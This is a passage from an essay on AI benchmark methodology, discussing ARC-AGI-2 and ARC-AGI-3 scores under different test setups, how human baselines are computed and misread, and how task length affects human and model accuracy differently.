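The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and most of the others come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one. The ranking also depends on the setup, with GPT-6.2 Astra first when the adapter is used and Claude Fable 5.2 first when it isn't.

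This also makes the comparison between static and interactive scores less reliable. GPT-5.6's 7.8% came from the standard setup, while some of the later scores on the same list came from the adapter. GPT-5.6 did fail at the games in the standard setup, but partly because that setup caused a failure of memory.

ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because, The Decoder reports, it wants to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who built special software for a task, and it expects a future AGI to manage without such help. This is a good reason to exclude software written for particular games, but a weaker one to exclude general memory features that the model was trained to use, since removing those is a bit like testing a person who isn't allowed to remember their own thoughts. The two setups measure different things, so anyone who cites a score as evidence of general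 intelligence should state which setup produced it.

The results for GPT-6 Astra also bear on whether intelligence requires long reasoning in a single response. With the standard setup, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so it evidently didn't need to deliberate at length before each move once it could build on its earlier work. It still took many actions to finish a game, so its reasoning may have been spread over the whole game.

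A single-turn test avoids most of these complications because the model doesn't need to explore, choose what to record or use an unfamiliar interface. An evaluator could put a record of one player's moves in a single prompt to test inference separately from exploration, as Banatt and colleagues did with their number rules.

Even near-perfect scores on the games haven't settled whether a model has general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and focus it on tasks that require new ideas. If general intelligence covers more than any one test can, then passing a test is a good reason to look for an ability it left out, though critics may see this as changing the standard after a model has met it.

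### What a human baseline means

Developers often compare a model's score with a single figure for human performance. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object that such a figure leaves out how much people differ. Suppose people average 60% on a test and a model scores 72%. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model beats about 99% of people when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about 73% when it is 20 points. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 32% of benchmark papers included any human baseline.

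The human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who attempted it. This supports the claim that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all. If each of ten people has a 40% chance of solving any given puzzle, at least two of them will succeed on about 95% of the puzzles. ARC Prize also selected the puzzles after testing, which guaranteed a score of 100%.

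Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call the presentation of these figures deceptive. They report that participants solved an average of 66% of the puzzles they attempted. The participants had limited time, earned money for each correct answer and lost nothing by skipping, so they had good reason to pass over puzzles that looked hard. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault conclude that a fair average lies somewhere between 0 and 66%.

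Their upper limit is uncertain, though. The study counted a puzzle as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds, so a person who moved on after ten seconds counted as having failed, even if they could have solved it with more time. Skipping could have pushed the average in either direction. Still, 66% is a much better guide to ordinary performance than 100%.

The human figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from a larger study of 458 participants, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes as controlled. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The forum commenter momom2 objects that this ignores everyone who failed and doesn't show how many did. For example, if ten people try a level and two finish, only those two people's actions count toward the baseline.

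OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the new settings, only 9.7 points lower. The gap looks much larger when the model is compared with a human score of 100%.

The same baseline makes later results more impressive, because it leaves out everyone who failed and is therefore stricter than a comparison with the median participant. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The official score can't show how far ahead the model was because, as The Decoder explains, a player earns no extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. The comparison also counts only actions, and a model can use far more computation than a person even when it takes fewer actions.

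### Why length affects people and models differently

There appear to be no published human scores on chains of linked problems, and a fair comparison would be hard to arrange. At five seconds a step, a person would need about three hours for the 2,176 additions that GPT-5 could do in one response. Most people would get tired or bored and start making mistakes. Someone who got one step in 500 wrong could do only about 111 steps with an 80% chance of getting the total right. GPT-5's score would be about twenty times higher, but this would only show that it adds more reliably.

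Models don't get tired, but their accuracy can also decline as their reasoning gets longer. A person can sleep on a problem or start again on a clean sheet, while a model in a single-turn test has to finish in one response. ARC-AGI-3's human testers worked in 90-minute sessions and attempted about nine games in each, so their scores don't measure how well people perform over much longer periods.

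A person and a model could therefore get the same score on chains of five problems and very different scores on chains of fifty. To compare them properly, an evaluator would have to test both at several lengths and state whether people could use paper, take breaks and review their work. The people should also solve the same problems separately while fresh, so the evaluator can tell a lack of ability from a lapse in concentration.
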